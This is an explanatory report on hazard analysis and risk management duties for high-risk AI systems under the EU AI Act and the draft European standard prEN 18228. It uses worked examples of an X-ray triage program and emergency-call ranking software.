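# Hazard analysis for AI systems under changing regulation and standards

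## What is a hazard analysis, and how does law come to require one?

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways in which a product or system could harm people. Engineers do one before the product goes into use, while they can still change the design, and review it when the product or its surroundings change. Makers of machinery, vehicles and medical devices have done this for decades.

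The EU AI Act, which the European Union published in July 2024 and amended in 2026, places a comparable duty on the providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. High-risk systems are those in categories the Act specifies, such as recruitment software and medical devices. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the Parliament's research service updates, the rules for these systems begin to apply in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. The Act takes its idea of safety from older product law and leaves most of the technical detail to standards bodies, so understanding the duty requires some knowledge of both.

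### From hazard to harm

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for committees that draft safety standards. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard.

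For example, a robot arm that lifts doors onto car bodies can crush a person against the frame. The IEC (2013), in its vocabulary of electrotechnical terms, would class this as a "crushing hazard". The hazard exists even while a fence keeps everyone out, but it can't injure anyone then. A hazardous situation arises when a part jams and a technician steps inside the fence to free it while the arm still has power. If the arm starts to move, that is a hazardous event in the guide's terms, and the crushed hand that may follow is the harm.

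The chain is harder to write down for software. Suppose a program reads a hospital's chest X-rays and moves the urgent ones to the top of the radiologist's queue, but it misses a collapsed lung and the scan drops to the bottom. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, says that wrong information injures nobody directly and is better understood as one link in a chain of causes that can lead to a hazard. It reports that many companies therefore use the word "hazard" only for the last element in the chain before the hazardous situation. In the X-ray example, the misreading is a cause and the hazard is delayed treatment. The hazardous situation is a patient with a collapsed lung whom no doctor knows about, and the harm is whatever the delay does to the patient.

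The wording of a hazard affects which causes an analyst finds. "Software error" names a single cause, so an analyst who writes it in the hazard column may well look no further. If the hazard is "delayed treatment", the analyst can work backwards to everything that could cause it, including causes that involve no error by the program. For example, the network may go down, or a radiologist may come to trust the order of the queue so much that she leaves the last scans for the morning.

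The AI Act also widens what counts as harm. Suppose the program overlooks collapsed lungs more often in women, because most of the scans in its training data came from men. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, harm means physical injury or damage to health, as Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) explains, so an analyst would look for women whose health had suffered. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The Austrian regulator, in RTR's *Risk levels of AI systems*, takes damage to include psychological, social and economic damage as well as physical. Discrimination then belongs in the analysis as a harm in its own right, even if no patient is physically injured. The Act itself defines neither "harm" nor "hazard". Evas (2024), in *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards*,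 a set of slides from the European Commission, uses the usual meanings from other EU product laws, where harm is injury or damage and a hazard is a potential source of harm.

### Probability, severity and where to draw the line

The Act does define "risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines it as the probability that a harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. Guide 51 has the same definition, and the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* entry quotes a nearly identical one from the EU's 2023 general product safety regulation.

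Guide 51 breaks the probability down further, into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Some invented numbers for the robot arm show how these work together. A technician enters the fenced area 200 times a year. In one entry out of 10,000 the arm starts while she is inside, and half the time she cannot get clear. Multiplying the three gives

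200 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 0.01

crushed hands a year, or one in a hundred years.

Analysts generally sort severity into a few broad classes. The risk lexicon of OPSS, the British product-safety office, describes a range from effects that first aid can treat to long-term damage to health or death. A risk matrix then pairs each severity class with each band of probability and marks which pairs are acceptable. The matrix below is also an invented example.

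| How often the harm occurs, per machine | First aid is enough | Lasting injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than once in 10 years | reduce | reduce | reduce |
| Once in 10 to 1,000 years | accept | reduce | reduce |
| Once in 1,000 to 100,000 years | accept | accept | reduce |
| Less than once in 100,000 years | accept | accept | accept |

The line of acceptability steps down between the two words. A crushed hand once in a hundred years falls in the second row, under lasting injury, so the designers have to reduce the risk. They fit a switch that cuts the power whenever the gate in the fence opens. If the switch fails in one entry out of 100, the arm crushes a hand once in 10,000 years, and the risk moves down a row and across the line. The risk left after protective measures is called the residual risk.

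Much of this rests on judgement. The second row groups a harm that occurs every 11 years with one that occurs every 900. The matrix counts harms per machine, so a manufacturer that sells 1,000 arms without the switch should expect ten crushed hands a year from a risk of one per arm per century. (Warren Forensics recommends counting the number of exposed people as part of severity, which would catch this.) No one can measure where the staircase should run, either. ISO/IEC tie tolerable risk to the current values of society and to a balance between absolute safety and what designers can achieve, with cost as one of the factors. They add that the tolerable level needs review when new technology or knowledge makes an improvement affordable. A risk that was acceptable when the designers signed off the arm may therefore become unacceptable later, even if the arm hasn't changed.

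The X-ray program's risk is hard to estimate reliably. Say the hospital takes 50,000 scans a year, 100 of them show a collapsed lung, and the program misses 2% of those, or two patients a year. That 2% comes from a test on one collection of scans. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the miss rate rises to 6%, the risk triples even though the program hasn't changed. Severity is also hard to rate when the harm is discrimination, which has no place on a scale from first aid to death. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists fundamental rights among the new elements that AI brings to product safety practice.

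### The search and the process around it

Hazard analysis is one part of risk management, the wider process of analysing risks, judging them, reducing them and checking the result over the system's life. Guide 51 sets out a cycle in which designers first identify who will use the product, its intended use, and how people can be expected to misuse it. They then look for hazards at every stage from installation to disposal, estimate each risk and compare it with the tolerable level. If a risk is too high, they reduce it and repeat the cycle. In the guide, "risk analysis" means looking for hazards and estimating the risks, and "risk assessment" also includes the comparison.

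In the guide's reduction step, designers should first try to remove the hazard or shrink the risk through the design itself, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for the user. Design comes first because guards can fail and people can ignore instructions, but a robot arm too weak to crush a hand can't crush one even then. In the hospital, a comparable design measure might be a queue that puts every scan in front of a radiologist within an hour, whatever its rank. An alarm for scans that have waited too long would be a guard. A note in the manual about the program's error rate would be information, and a poor substitute for either.

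Every later step depends on the search for hazards. If nobody writes a hazard down, nobody estimates its risk or guards against it, and the file can still look complete. Even "safe", as Guide 51 defines it, means protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm, not from all hazards, as the word is popularly understood. Analysts have long experience of how robot arms injure people but much less experience with new kinds of AI system, so for these systems it matters more which search method they use and how much evidence there is that it finds hazards.

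### How the EU divides the work

A company might do all this out of prudence, but EU law requires it of the manufacturers of many products. These laws share a common plan, the New Legislative Framework. Evas counts 26 legal acts in it, including those on machinery, medical devices and toys, and the AI Act follows the same plan.

Under this plan, legislators write only the essential requirements, which set the level of protection a product must reach, and standards bodies work out the technical detail. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a Romanian news report, gives the example of a law that can require a toy to be safe while a technical standard lists the tests the manufacturer has to run. One essential requirement in the AI Act is that the provider run a risk management system, which includes identifying and analysing foreseeable risks (Article 9). Standards set out how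 the provider can do this.

Three organisations write European standards. According to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026), CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, covers most sectors; CENELEC covers electrical technology; and ETSI covers telecommunications and information technology. Experts from industry, public authorities, consumer organisations, trade unions and universities write the text. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards.

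A harmonised standard is one that European standards organisations adopt at the Commission's request, under a procedure set out in *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012). The Commission's request specifies requirements for the content and a deadline, and the organisations have a month to say whether they accept. The regulation calls for standards based on consensus. Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a request or adopt a standard. Commission officials attend the meetings of JTC 21 as observers but do not draft. When the text is ready, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Gândul puts the number of harmonised standards at about 3,650, out of some 27,000 European standards.

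Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, a provider who follows it gains a presumption of conformity: the provider counts as having met the legal requirements that the standard covers, and the burden of proof moves to the authorities. If a regulator thinks the hazard analysis for the X-ray program is inadequate, but the provider followed a cited standard, the regulator must show that the program breaks the law. The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant article, *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. An annex to each cited standard will therefore match its clauses to the articles of the Act, so providers can see where the presumption ends.

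Following a standard remains voluntary, as the 2012 regulation's definition of a standard specifies. A provider may use another method, but must then demonstrate that it satisfies the same duty. That may be a reasonable choice for a large company with its own safety department. Gândul notes that small firms have limited means to develop their own test methods, and for them the standard is likely to be the only practical option. European courts have also treated the standards that EU legislation refers to as part of EU law, and held that the public must have free access to them, which is a little hard to reconcile with the idea that they are optional.

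This division of labour works best when the legal requirement is clear. In a recital to the same regulation, the European Union (2012) asked for essential requirements precise enough that the standards bodies cannot misinterpret them. "Reasonably foreseeable risks" is not very precise, so a committee has to decide how much of the hazard analysis to do itself. Guide 51 gives committees two options. The committee can assess the known hazards of a specific product and write the results into the standard, in which case the manufacturer largely adopts the committee's analysis. Or it can prescribe a process and leave each manufacturer to find the hazards. The JRC expects the second option for the AI Act. In its brief, it asks for firm requirements on processes and outcomes but accepts that standards need not prescribe specific measures for every AI system. A provider who follows such a standard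 still has to do its own hazard analysis.

### Two meanings of risk

The Commission prefers to build on international standards where it can, and an agreement between CEN and ISO allows European committees to adopt an ISO standard in full. International standards on AI risk already exist, but the Commission could not simply build on them for risk management, largely because of a definition.

ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on the objectives of the organisation that manages the risk. Evas notes that under definitions of this type, a deviation from the expected counts as risk whether it is positive or negative. ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 guidance document, applies this approach to AI.

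The company behind the X-ray program could keep an excellent risk register of this kind. It might list a late launch, a lawsuit, a competitor's price cut and the chance of selling twice as many licences as planned. It would include harm to patients only where that harm threatened something the company wanted. Liability insurance would be a sensible measure against the lawsuit because it lowers the risk to the company, but it does not protect the patient with the collapsed lung.

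Under ISO 31000, a company chooses its own objectives. If it includes patient safety, the two definitions lead to much the same list. But the AI Act fixes the objectives as health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company can follow the management standard faithfully while leaving one of these out. A company therefore cannot show compliance with a law about harm to people by following a standard built on its own objectives.

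Evas's slides include an assessment by Josep Soler Garrido of the Joint Research Centre, who compared the Act with ISO/IEC 23894 and with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. Besides their definition of risk, he criticised the standards for concentrating on the organisation at the expense of the product and for containing few requirements. The shortage of requirements matters a great deal on its own because, as the JRC brief states, a document made up only of guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. These are the views of Commission staff, and the committees behind the international standards might well dispute them. But the Commission decides which standards to cite, so its view is the one that counts for a provider seeking the presumption.

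JTC 21 has consequently had to draft European texts for the Act where it might otherwise have adopted international ones. CEN and CENELEC published the first of the harmonised standards, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The Commission estimates that a new standard takes six years on average and hopes to reduce that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The JRC describes AI techniques moving from the laboratory into products very quickly, and observes that existing international standards do not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. AI practice therefore continues to change after a committee has agreed on the text of a standard.

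## What must a provider analyse under the EU AI Act?

Most of the harmonised standards are still in development, so a provider that wants to begin a hazard analysis has to work from the text of the AI Act. Article 9 requires this analysis only for high-risk systems, and the provider must first determine whether its system is high-risk.

### Which systems are high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

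Under the product route in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before it goes on sale. Annex I includes the laws on toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices. The X-ray program from the previous section is a medical device in its own right, so it is high-risk if the device rules require an outside check. Some product laws let a manufacturer who follows harmonised standards do the assessment itself, and parts of industry had hoped that this would also take their systems out of the high-risk category. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the Commission rejects that reading.

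The listed-use route, in Article 6(2), classifies systems as high-risk based on Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. These uses include recruitment and credit scoring, the latter being one of the examples in the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. A provider can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task such as converting CVs into a common file format. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Mondaq's commentary explains that the Commission also would not let a provider split a system into modules and claim the exemption for each one.

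The 2026 amendment moved machinery, such as the robot arm from the previous section, into a part of Annex I where most of the Act, including Article 9, does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028. The maker of an AI system that stops the arm when someone enters the fenced area should therefore expect a duty similar to Article 9's, but under machinery law.

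### The amended "safety component"

For AI inside a larger product, the product route depends on the meaning of "safety component". The original definition, in Article 3(14), covered a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. It did not define "safety function". Legislators concluded that this could cover too many systems, and changed the definition in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

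Under the new text, a component has a safety function if it is meant to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. The provider determines this purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A new Article 6(1a) adds that systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, convenience and the like are not safety components.

The final Article 3(14) keeps the failure test, and a new Article 6(1b) repeats it as an exception to Article 6(1a). A system whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, so a provider cannot avoid the duty by describing it as an efficiency tool.

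The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) discuss an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The system is meant to save energy and has no safety function. But if it cuts the air supply too far, the gas burns incompletely and produces carbon monoxide, which can kill the household. Under the old definition, the Commission concluded that the optimiser is a safety component if the appliance's design allows a failure to lead to carbon monoxide, explosion or fire. The result should be the same under the new definition. Article 6(1a) would exclude the optimiser as a performance tool, but Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion. Software that merely schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure leads to a cold house or a higher bill.

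The Act is less clear about damage to property. Article 3(14) mentions persons or property, whereas Article 6(1b) refers to health and safety without specifying whose. If an optimiser's failure could ruin a boiler but hurt nobody, its provider could argue that Article 6(1a) excludes the optimiser and that no other provision reverses the exclusion.

Under the failure test, the provider has to do a small hazard analysis just to learn whether the optimiser is a safety component, because it must work out how the optimiser could fail and what would happen next. The European Commission offers a starting list of failures that includes wrong outputs, loss of function, drift in performance and errors of timing, and it asks for more than a theoretical possibility of danger. If the boiler has an independent sensor that shuts off the gas when carbon monoxide appears, the provider may be able to show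 that a software failure endangers no one, but it would still need the analysis to do so.

As of early October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have issued the final guidelines. It published the draft on 19 May and later extended the consultation to 23 July. Secure Privacy, a software vendor, expects adoption by the end of the year in its blog post *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The draft quotes the old definition, so at least that passage needs revision. Even a final text will not be legally binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), which introduce the same package, leave authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

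### Article 9, step by step

The Digital Omnibus did not amend Article 9. Its current text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. (Older commentary often follows the Commission's 2021 proposal. Legislators later inserted a new paragraph 3, so the rule on residual risk, for example, was paragraph 4 then and is paragraph 5 now.)

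The article requires the provider to maintain a risk management system throughout the AI system's life and review it regularly. The provider first identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. For the X-ray program, these risks include the missed collapsed lung and the possibility that the program misses collapsed lungs more often in women.

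The Act defines neither "known" nor "reasonably foreseeable". A provider could hardly call a risk unknown if another hospital had publicly reported a patient harmed by a similar program. It is less clear how long a provider must search for harms that have not happened yet. Article 9 does not require more effort where the possible harm is worse, though such a rule would be sensible.

The provider then estimates and evaluates the risks of using the system for its intended purpose and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines this misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a hospital might run the X-ray program on children although the provider meant it for adults, or a radiologist might take a low place in the queue as evidence that a patient is healthy.

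The identification step mentions only the intended purpose, and misuse first appears in the estimation step. Read literally, the text requires the provider to estimate risks from misuse without first requiring it to identify them. The duty to adopt measures also refers only to risks from the identification step, although paragraph 5 refers to risks "identified and evaluated" under all of paragraph 2. The safest course is to look for risks from both intended use and misuse from the start, since a provider can't estimate a risk it hasn't identified.

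Once the system is in use, the provider must also evaluate other risks that emerge from its post-market monitoring, the data it collects from customers after sale. If several hospitals report that the program performs worse with a new scanner, that information has to go back into the analysis. (What happens when the provider modifies the system after sale is a separate matter, and a later section covers it.)

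Paragraph 3 limits the analysis to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. A hospital with too few radiologists to read any scan on time has a serious safety problem, but the X-ray company can't hire more for the hospital. A risk can still fall within the limit when the provider can't prevent its cause. For example, the company can't keep the hospital's network running, but it can make the queue revert to order of arrival when the connection drops.

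The measures follow the same order as in Guide 51. The provider should eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it adds controls for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers (the organisations that use the system) information and, where appropriate, training. When choosing measures, it must consider what a deployer can be expected to know, so a warning that only a statistician would understand is a weak measure in a hospital.

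After these measures, the residual risk "associated with each hazard" must be acceptable, and so must the overall residual risk. The overall test matters because small risks add up. If a machine has 20 hazards that each cause a lasting injury once in 2,000 years, each one is acceptable under the invented matrix from the previous section. Together they cause a lasting injury once in 100 years, which the same matrix marks for reduction.

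Article 9 also requires testing before the system goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set beforehand. The timing prevents the provider from looking at the results and then choosing a threshold that the system happens to meet. Suppose the X-ray company decides that its program may miss at most 3% of collapsed lungs and that it wants 95% confidence in the result. It could test the program on 99 scans that show a collapsed lung and require it to find every one. A program that misses 3% would pass such a test with a probability of

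0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%, so a pass is good evidence. But a program that misses only 2%, and is therefore good enough, would pass just 13.5% of the time (0.98⁹⁹ ≈ 0.135). The company would do better with a larger test that allows for a few misses. The Act leaves all these figures to the provider, so long as they suit the intended purpose.

Finally, the provider must consider whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, as appropriate, on other vulnerable groups. The article ties this to the system's intended purpose, but the provider should also consider misuse, such as a hospital using a program designed for adults on children.

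Many providers, such as medical device makers, already manage risk under another EU law, and Article 9(10) lets them combine the two processes. The Digital Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where product laws, including those on medical devices, give equal or better protection, so that parts of Article 9 and several other articles need not apply in full.

Article 9 describes a process but leaves out most of its content. It prescribes no method for finding hazards and does not list any. A provider could have four engineers discuss hazards for an afternoon or spend six months on a formal analysis, and the article gives no criterion for which is enough. It also does not set an acceptable level of risk or specify who judges it. In practice, the provider judges first, and an authority may later disagree. The draft European standard prEN 18228 is meant to turn the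 duty into a working procedure.

### Eighty-seven requirements

Some of the missing content might be elsewhere in the Act, since the articles after Article 9 set requirements for data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich checked how much of it is there. They split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 candidate requirements. They then removed the whole of Article 8, as well as permissions, duties on bodies such as the Commission, and sentences that only introduce others. This left 87 requirements.

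Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research then independently sorted the requirements by whether each one directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, called for a process, or called for documentation. Raters could add a second label. They stated their confidence in each label, and the team weighted the votes accordingly.

| Article | Requirements | Address an AI-specific risk source |
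|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | 18 | 0 |
| 10, data | 19 | 11 |
| 11, technical documentation | 6 | 0 |
| 12, record-keeping | 8 | 0 |
| 13, information for deployers | 16 | 2 |
| 14, human oversight | 12 | 8 |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 87 | 27 |

Of the other 60 requirements, 40 concern processes and 20 concern documentation. The count for Article 9 is zero even though the article requires providers to identify every known and reasonably foreseeable risk, including those specific to AI. The raters classed this requirement as a process because the article lists none of these risks. Schnitzer and colleagues read the zero as a sign that legislators deliberately left identification to providers.

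The team also derived a list of 40 risk sources, including unrepresentative data, automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output) and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. They drew the list from the 44 requirements that at least one rater had linked to an AI-specific risk, so it is broader than you would expect from the figure of 27.

The team used Fleiss' kappa to measure how far the raters agreed when sorting the requirements. A value of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The overall value was 0.69. For the AI-specific category it was 0.61, exactly the team's minimum for "substantial" agreement, and one pair of raters reached only 0.46 on a related measure for pairs. The raters therefore agreed least on the category that produced the headline result. They also came from the same institution and had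 similar training, so their agreement shows that they applied the scheme consistently, but a lawyer or a radiologist might have sorted the requirements differently. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge both points. I think "about a third" is a fair description of the Act, but the exact count of 27 is much less secure.

The analysis also uses the Act as it stood before the Digital Omnibus. Three of the 40 sources, all about sensitive information, come from a paragraph of Article 10 that legislators have since moved to a new Article 4a. The duty still applies, but the list of sources needs updating.

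The list's omissions may matter more to an analyst than its contents. Schnitzer and colleagues note that the AI-specific requirements do not explicitly address distribution shift or emergent behaviour, although established catalogues of AI risk usually do. Distribution shift occurs when the data a system meets in use differ from the data it learned from. In the previous section, a new scanner caused such a shift, and the X-ray program missed three times as many cases. Emergent behaviour is behaviour that developers neither designed nor expected. Schnitzer and colleagues also name model explainability as a gap, which is a little puzzling, since their own list includes output that people cannot interpret.

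Other wording in the Act comes close to covering these gaps. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, which is hard to achieve if the provider ignores distribution shift. A recital to the Digital Omnibus lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the Act's requirements address. A provider that used the 40 sources as a checklist could still miss both hazards. It could then breach Article 9, because both are well known to specialists and therefore foreseeable. Schnitzer and colleagues describe the list as a minimum and a starting point.

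### How much risk reduction is enough?

Once the provider has found a hazard, it has to decide when to stop reducing the risk. Article 9(5) sets two tests. The residual risk must be acceptable, and the provider must have reduced risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". If the provider has done everything feasible and the risk is still unacceptable, it can't put the system on the market. The dispute is about whether the provider must further reduce a risk that is already acceptable when it is feasible to do so.

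Suppose 40 hospitals use the X-ray program and together see 4,000 collapsed lungs a year. At a miss rate of 2%, the program misses 80 of them. Retraining it on more varied scans would cost €300,000 and cut that to 40. Adding a second, independently built model would cost another €20 million and cut it to 39.

On a strict reading, the company must take both measures, because both are technically feasible and the design clause does not mention cost. The design clause also lacks the words "where appropriate", which appear in the neighbouring clauses on controls and training. Legislators used a softer test in the Digital Omnibus. When they banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without consent, they asked some providers for "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, but they did not change the wording of Article 9. The comparison with the Omnibus is weak evidence at most, because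 the amendment was mainly about simplification and deadlines, and its drafters may never have discussed the point.

The case for proportionality draws on the rest of the Act. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate. Its paragraph 4 calls for an appropriate balance in carrying out the measures, and Recital 64 calls for them to be proportionate as well as effective. Some lawyers therefore read the Act in line with ALARP, a principle from safety regulation under which a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". On this reading, a company can stop when the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. The X-ray company would have to retrain its program but could probably decline the second model.

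Under the strict reading, a provider would never finish, because more data and more testing are almost always feasible and nearly always help a little. The problem with the proportionate reading is that the company paying for a measure also decides how much harm to other people would justify the expense.

Article 8 suggests a compromise between them, since providers must meet the requirements in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art. If competent developers routinely retrain on varied scans, the X-ray company should do so whatever its budget, and it could consider cost only for measures beyond established practice. Article 17 supports this, because it lets small companies run simpler quality management systems but holds them to the same level of protection. This seems to me the most defensible reading, but no court has ruled on it yet because the duties don't apply until December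 2027 at the earliest.

Even a settled rule on cost would leave some choices open. Suppose 100 patients a year have a collapsed lung, half of them women, and the company can choose between two versions of its program. One misses 2% of cases in men and 4% in women, or three patients a year. The other misses 3.2% in both groups, or 3.2 patients a year. Both are feasible and cost the same. The second treats women and men equally but misses slightly more people, and Article 9 protects health and fundamental rights without ranking them. The company has to choose and be able to defend its choice to an authority, so it should record the version it rejected and why.

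## How does the draft European standard turn the duty into a procedure?

The draft standard for Article 9 is prEN 18228, a 71-page document on AI risk management. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard.) JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). CEN put the draft out for comment in May 2026.

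The full text of the draft standard is only available for purchase, but a free sample, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and some definitions. A catalogue page, iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, reproduces more of the definitions. These sources show which steps a provider has to take and in what order, but much less about how demanding each step is.

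The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but specifying acceptable levels is outside its scope. A company that follows every clause must still decide for itself how much risk to accept.

In an invented example, a company sells software that listens to emergency calls and ranks them by urgency, so dispatchers know where to send the next ambulance. Annex III of the Act lists such systems, so the software is high-risk. In a year it ranks 100,000 calls, of which 2,000 are life-threatening. It ranks 20 of those 2,000 too low, a miss rate of 1%.

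### A procedure adapted from medical devices

JTC 21's draft has much the same structure as ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, which manufacturers have long followed.

| Stage | ISO 14971 (2019) | prEN 18228 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Clause 4: process, management, competence, plan, file | Clause 4: the same, plus a separate part on acceptability criteria |
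| Life cycle | no separate clause | Clause 5 |
| Risk analysis | Clause 5: intended use and misuse, safety characteristics, hazards, estimation | Clause 6: the same steps, plus "risk scenarios" |
| Risk evaluation | Clause 6 | Clause 7 |
| Testing | no separate clause | Clause 8 |
| Risk control | Clause 7, including benefit-risk analysis | Clause 9, with no heading for benefit-risk analysis |
| Overall residual risk | Clause 8 | Clause 10 |
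| Review | Clause 9 | Clause 11 |
| After sale | Clause 10 | Clause 12 |

The draft's sentence about acceptable levels also matches one in the scope of ISO 14971 almost exactly, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers". The draft's definition of a risk management file comes directly from ISO 14971, and its definition of risk management comes from ISO/IEC Guide 63, a guide for committees that draft medical device standards.

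ISO 14971 was a reasonable model. The JRC had suggested harmonised product safety standards as a reference, and ISO 14971 covers everything from thermometers to pacemakers, so it describes a process and leaves the manufacturer to identify the hazards. An AI standard that must cover software for recruitment and for emergency calls needs the same flexibility. The maker of an AI medical device, such as the X-ray program, can also fit the new duties into a process it already runs.

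But JTC 21 changed the definition of harm that ISO 14971 shares with Guide 51. The draft adds interference with fundamental rights, and counts damage to property or the environment only when it can lead to such interference or to injury or damage to health. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article by VDE, a German electrical engineering association that also sells advice on the Act, describes this change as an expansion of ISO 14971. Under the draft, providers must assess discrimination and intrusion on privacy, and set criteria for when such risks are acceptable.

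The absence of a benefit-risk analysis may matter just as much. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer may accept a risk that it cannot practicably reduce further if the medical benefits outweigh it. The patient who bears the risk usually also stands to benefit. This reasoning is much harder to defend for the emergency software, because one caller may die while other callers get ambulances sooner.

JTC 21 could in principle have started from the international AI standards, but Commission staff judged that neither ISO/IEC 23894 nor ISO/IEC 42001 fitted the Act, mainly because both concentrate on an organisation's own objectives. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an analysis of the Commission's original proposal, had earlier treated emerging standards such as ISO/IEC 23894 as a possible starting point. The definition of risk also caused problems during drafting. According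 to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), the Commission responded by preparing an amendment to its request that defined risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The draft now uses this definition, and its scope excludes risks faced by organisations. ISO 31000, the general standard behind ISO/IEC 23894, appears only in a one-page annex.

ISO/IEC 42001 may still become a European standard. ETUC reported that CEN and CENELEC were consulting on its adoption until February 2026 but did not intend it for harmonisation under the Act. A provider could therefore hold a certificate for it and gain no presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess how its AI systems affect individuals and society. But an auditor could certify the emergency software company for running that assessment well even if nobody there had decided, as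 the draft requires, whether 20 missed calls a year are acceptable.

### Criteria before hazards

Clause 4 puts this decision early, before the search for hazards. Management adopts a policy for setting acceptability criteria. The provider then sets criteria for individual residual risks and, through a separate process, for the overall residual risk. The draft has about four pages on these criteria and about two on identifying hazards and the scenarios they lead to.

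Suppose the emergency software company's management decides before any testing that the software may rank at most 1% of life-threatening calls too low. The company still has to justify that figure, and the draft has an annex on objective evidence for this purpose. The company could look at how often dispatchers make the same mistake without the software, and at what comparable products achieve. The draft defines the state of the art as currently and generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. The company therefore wouldn't have to match a laboratory prototype, but it couldn't excuse a poor miss rate by citing equally poor products if accepted practice had improved.

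Like Guide 51, the draft ties acceptable risk to the current values of society, but no one has asked the public how many emergency calls a computer may misjudge. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* took the phrase to imply a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, which does not set a numerical limit. The draft's definitions describe consultation as useful here and include "proxies", such as advocacy groups or independent experts, who can represent the people a system is likely to affect. For the emergency software, these might be patients' associations and organisations of recent immigrants.

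The provider writes a risk management plan and keeps a file of all the records the process produces. Clause 4 also covers staff competence. The emergency software company would need someone who understands speech recognition and someone who has worked in a dispatch centre. Because of the wider definition of harm, it would also need someone who knows discrimination law.

### From intended purpose to risk scenario

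The analysis in clause 6 begins with the intended purpose. For the emergency software, this might be to rank calls in one language for trained dispatchers who make the final decision. The analysis then covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. The draft puts this under risk identification, which closes the gap in Article 9's wording.

A note in the draft adds that misuse may be intentional or unintentional. A tired dispatcher who stops listening to calls near the bottom of the queue misuses the software unintentionally. A caller with a sprained ankle misuses it intentionally by reporting "chest pain" after learning that those words move a call up the queue. Either could delay an ambulance for someone else.

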